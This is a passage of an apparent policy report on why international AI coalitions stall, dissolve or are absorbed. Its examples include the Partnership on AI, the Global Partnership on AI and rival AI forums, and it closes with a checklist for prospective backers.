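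Most vetoes are less dramatic, because members stop making proposals when they know that one objection will block them. An interviewee from the secretariat of the Platform on Disaster Displacement, which works on people forced from their homes by disasters, told Wanner-Freyland and Miljand that its partners basically had to go for unanimity, "and that doesn't really work". The secretariat could only go as far as every partner wanted.

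Early signs that a coalition is stalling are a text that gets shorter with each draft and an agenda item that returns meeting after meeting. One remedy is to try for consensus until a fixed date and then vote. Another is to let a reluctant member stay out of an activity without stopping it. The European Space Agency runs most of its programmes this way. Members must pay for a basic science programme and choose which of the others to join. An AI laboratory could require all members to fund its first model and make defence or medical models optional. The drawback is that the budget for each optional programme remains uncertain until members choose.

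### Company dominance and walkouts

Giving companies and non-profit organisations equal seats on a board does not guarantee them equal influence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice in the field, and they balanced its board between the two groups. The digital rights group Access Now left in October 2020. It said it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which a body working by agreement with technology companies was unlikely to adopt.

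The same year, the non-profit MSI Integrity reached a broader conclusion after a decade of studying 40 international standard-setting bodies of this type. It found that they had not been effective at holding companies to account or protecting the people companies harm, although they could be useful places to learn and build trust.

Companies are not always to blame when a partnership fails. According to Pattberg and Widerberg, international organisations or state agencies led most of the Johannesburg partnerships, so company control cannot explain the general record. But they do report that some partnerships helped controversial technologies, including nuclear energy and PVC, win recognition at the UN.

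An outside group usually loses interest before it leaves. Its director stops attending and sends a junior colleague, and the body keeps postponing the group's proposals to the next meeting. A backer can ask the secretariat to name one decision that a company changed because of the body. If it can't name any after two or three years, the outside members are mainly lending the body their reputation.

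Adding seats won't fix a stalled coalition. Pattberg and Widerberg mention that successful organisations have limited how much money comes from any single source, which makes it harder for one funder to set the agenda. Members also need duties that an outsider can verify, such as publishing a test result by a certain date. Organisers should tell charities whether they are joining a discussion group or a body with enforcement powers. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI will face this question when it invites its first charity.

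### Rival forums

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at a conference in Shanghai, and his government suggested putting the organisation's headquarters there. Three days before the conference opened, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Western governments already had their own groups, including the G7's process on AI and a network of safety institutes.

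Rival forums do little harm to a shared laboratory, since a country can help pay for one in Europe and still attend meetings in Shanghai. They are a greater threat to an oversight body, because a developer who dislikes its tests can seek approval from a more lenient one. Small governments also have few AI officials, so attending one forum can mean missing another.

Rivalry between sponsors has some benefits for middle powers and poorer countries, since two sponsors that want their signature may both offer computing time or training. That advantage lasts only while these countries are free to sign with both. An invitation that asks a government to stay out of other bodies, as the State Department's draft letter of August 2026 did, is therefore a clear warning.

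Pattberg and Widerberg recommend that founders map the existing organisations in their field and check their own goals against theirs before launch, to avoid conflicting rules. In AI, founders could start with routine technical matters. If two forums used the same incident report format or accepted each other's test results, a developer would gain less by choosing between them. Founders can also state in their rules that members may join other bodies, and admit staff from rival bodies as observers.

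### Absorption by a larger organisation

A coalition can also be absorbed by the organisation that hosts it. Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020 with 15 members and brought governments and outside experts together on practical projects. The OECD housed its secretariat, while centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts. In July 2024, when it had 29 members, the partnership agreed to combine its work with the OECD's own AI programme. The combined body kept the partnership's name and had 44 member countries.

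It's debatable whether this was a failure. The work gained a permanent staff and more members, and Pattberg and Widerberg advise partnerships to use existing institutions where they can. But the partnership had been distinctive for its independent experts, who probably have less freedom inside an organisation that answers to governments. The change would satisfy backers who wanted a policy forum but might leave those who wanted an independent research network feeling misled.

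A host organization is likely to absorb a project when it pays the salaries, most of the project's members already belong to it, and one or two champions have to renew the budget each year. To stay separate, a project needs its own legal identity and more than one large funder. If its members would accept a merger, they should set the terms at the start, including who keeps the data and what happens to members that aren't governments. These terms matter far more for a laboratory than they did for the Global Partnership on AI, because whoever absorbs a laboratory also acquires its model weights.

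### Talks slower than the technology

Even a coalition that meets all its deadlines can end up building the wrong thing. Science|Business reports that projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, set their plans before ChatGPT launched and had little room to change them afterwards. The EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, wants to let scientists change course mid-project. The next research programme should include a "moonshot" on next-generation AI, but it doesn't start until 2028. If the trend used by Abecassis and colleagues continued, a leading training run would cost thirteen times as much that year as in 2025.

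Wanner-Freyland and Miljand heard the same complaint about inflexible funding from people with no connection to AI. One said that when elections changed the politics around a partnership, it could not change its strategy quickly because funders had already tied the money to particular tasks. Another said that only about 2% of a typical budget was free for new purposes, and wanted about half to be.

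Few finance ministries would hand over half a budget without conditions. As a compromise, the director could reassign perhaps a fifth of the budget and explain the reasons afterwards. The treaty could then fix the project's purpose, its total budget and its safety rules, and leave the size and design of models to a technical plan that the staff rewrite every year.

A draft agreement that names a particular chip, model size or benchmark is a sign that the talks are falling behind the technology. So is a gap between meetings that is longer than the time between new models. Founders can protect themselves by giving the technical plan an expiry date. If governments haven't signed by then, the experts have to write a new plan, which at least makes the effects of the delay visible to the ministers causing it.

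### A checklist for a prospective backer

A backer could ask the organisers these questions in an afternoon, and should request documents as well as answers. A poor answer to any of the first four is a good reason to withhold funding. The others are matters to negotiate before signing.

1. **Does this need a new shared project?** An existing body, a joint purchase or a national programme might do the job sooner.
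2. **What will exist in a year that doesn't exist now?** Two founders, asked separately, should give the same answer.
3. **Which members can the project not do without, and have they committed?** If one is missing, the organisers should have a smaller version that works without it.
4. **How much money has both legal approval and a payment date?** Ignore the headline total and compare this sum with the first year's costs.
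5. **Who works on it full time?** Look for a director, a budget and a legal entity, or the date by which each will be in place.
6. **What happens when one member says no?** There should be a deadline for reaching consensus and a vote after it.
7. **Who will speak for the project after the next election?** Each important government needs a second champion who isn't a politician.
8. **What can it require a company to do?** If the answer is nothing, treat it as a discussion group and pay accordingly.
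9. **May members join rival bodies?** Any promise of exclusivity, written or informal, should be known before signature.
10. **Who inherits the weights, data and machines if the project merges or closes?**
11. **What can the director change without asking every member?** The answer should include the technical plan and part of the budget.
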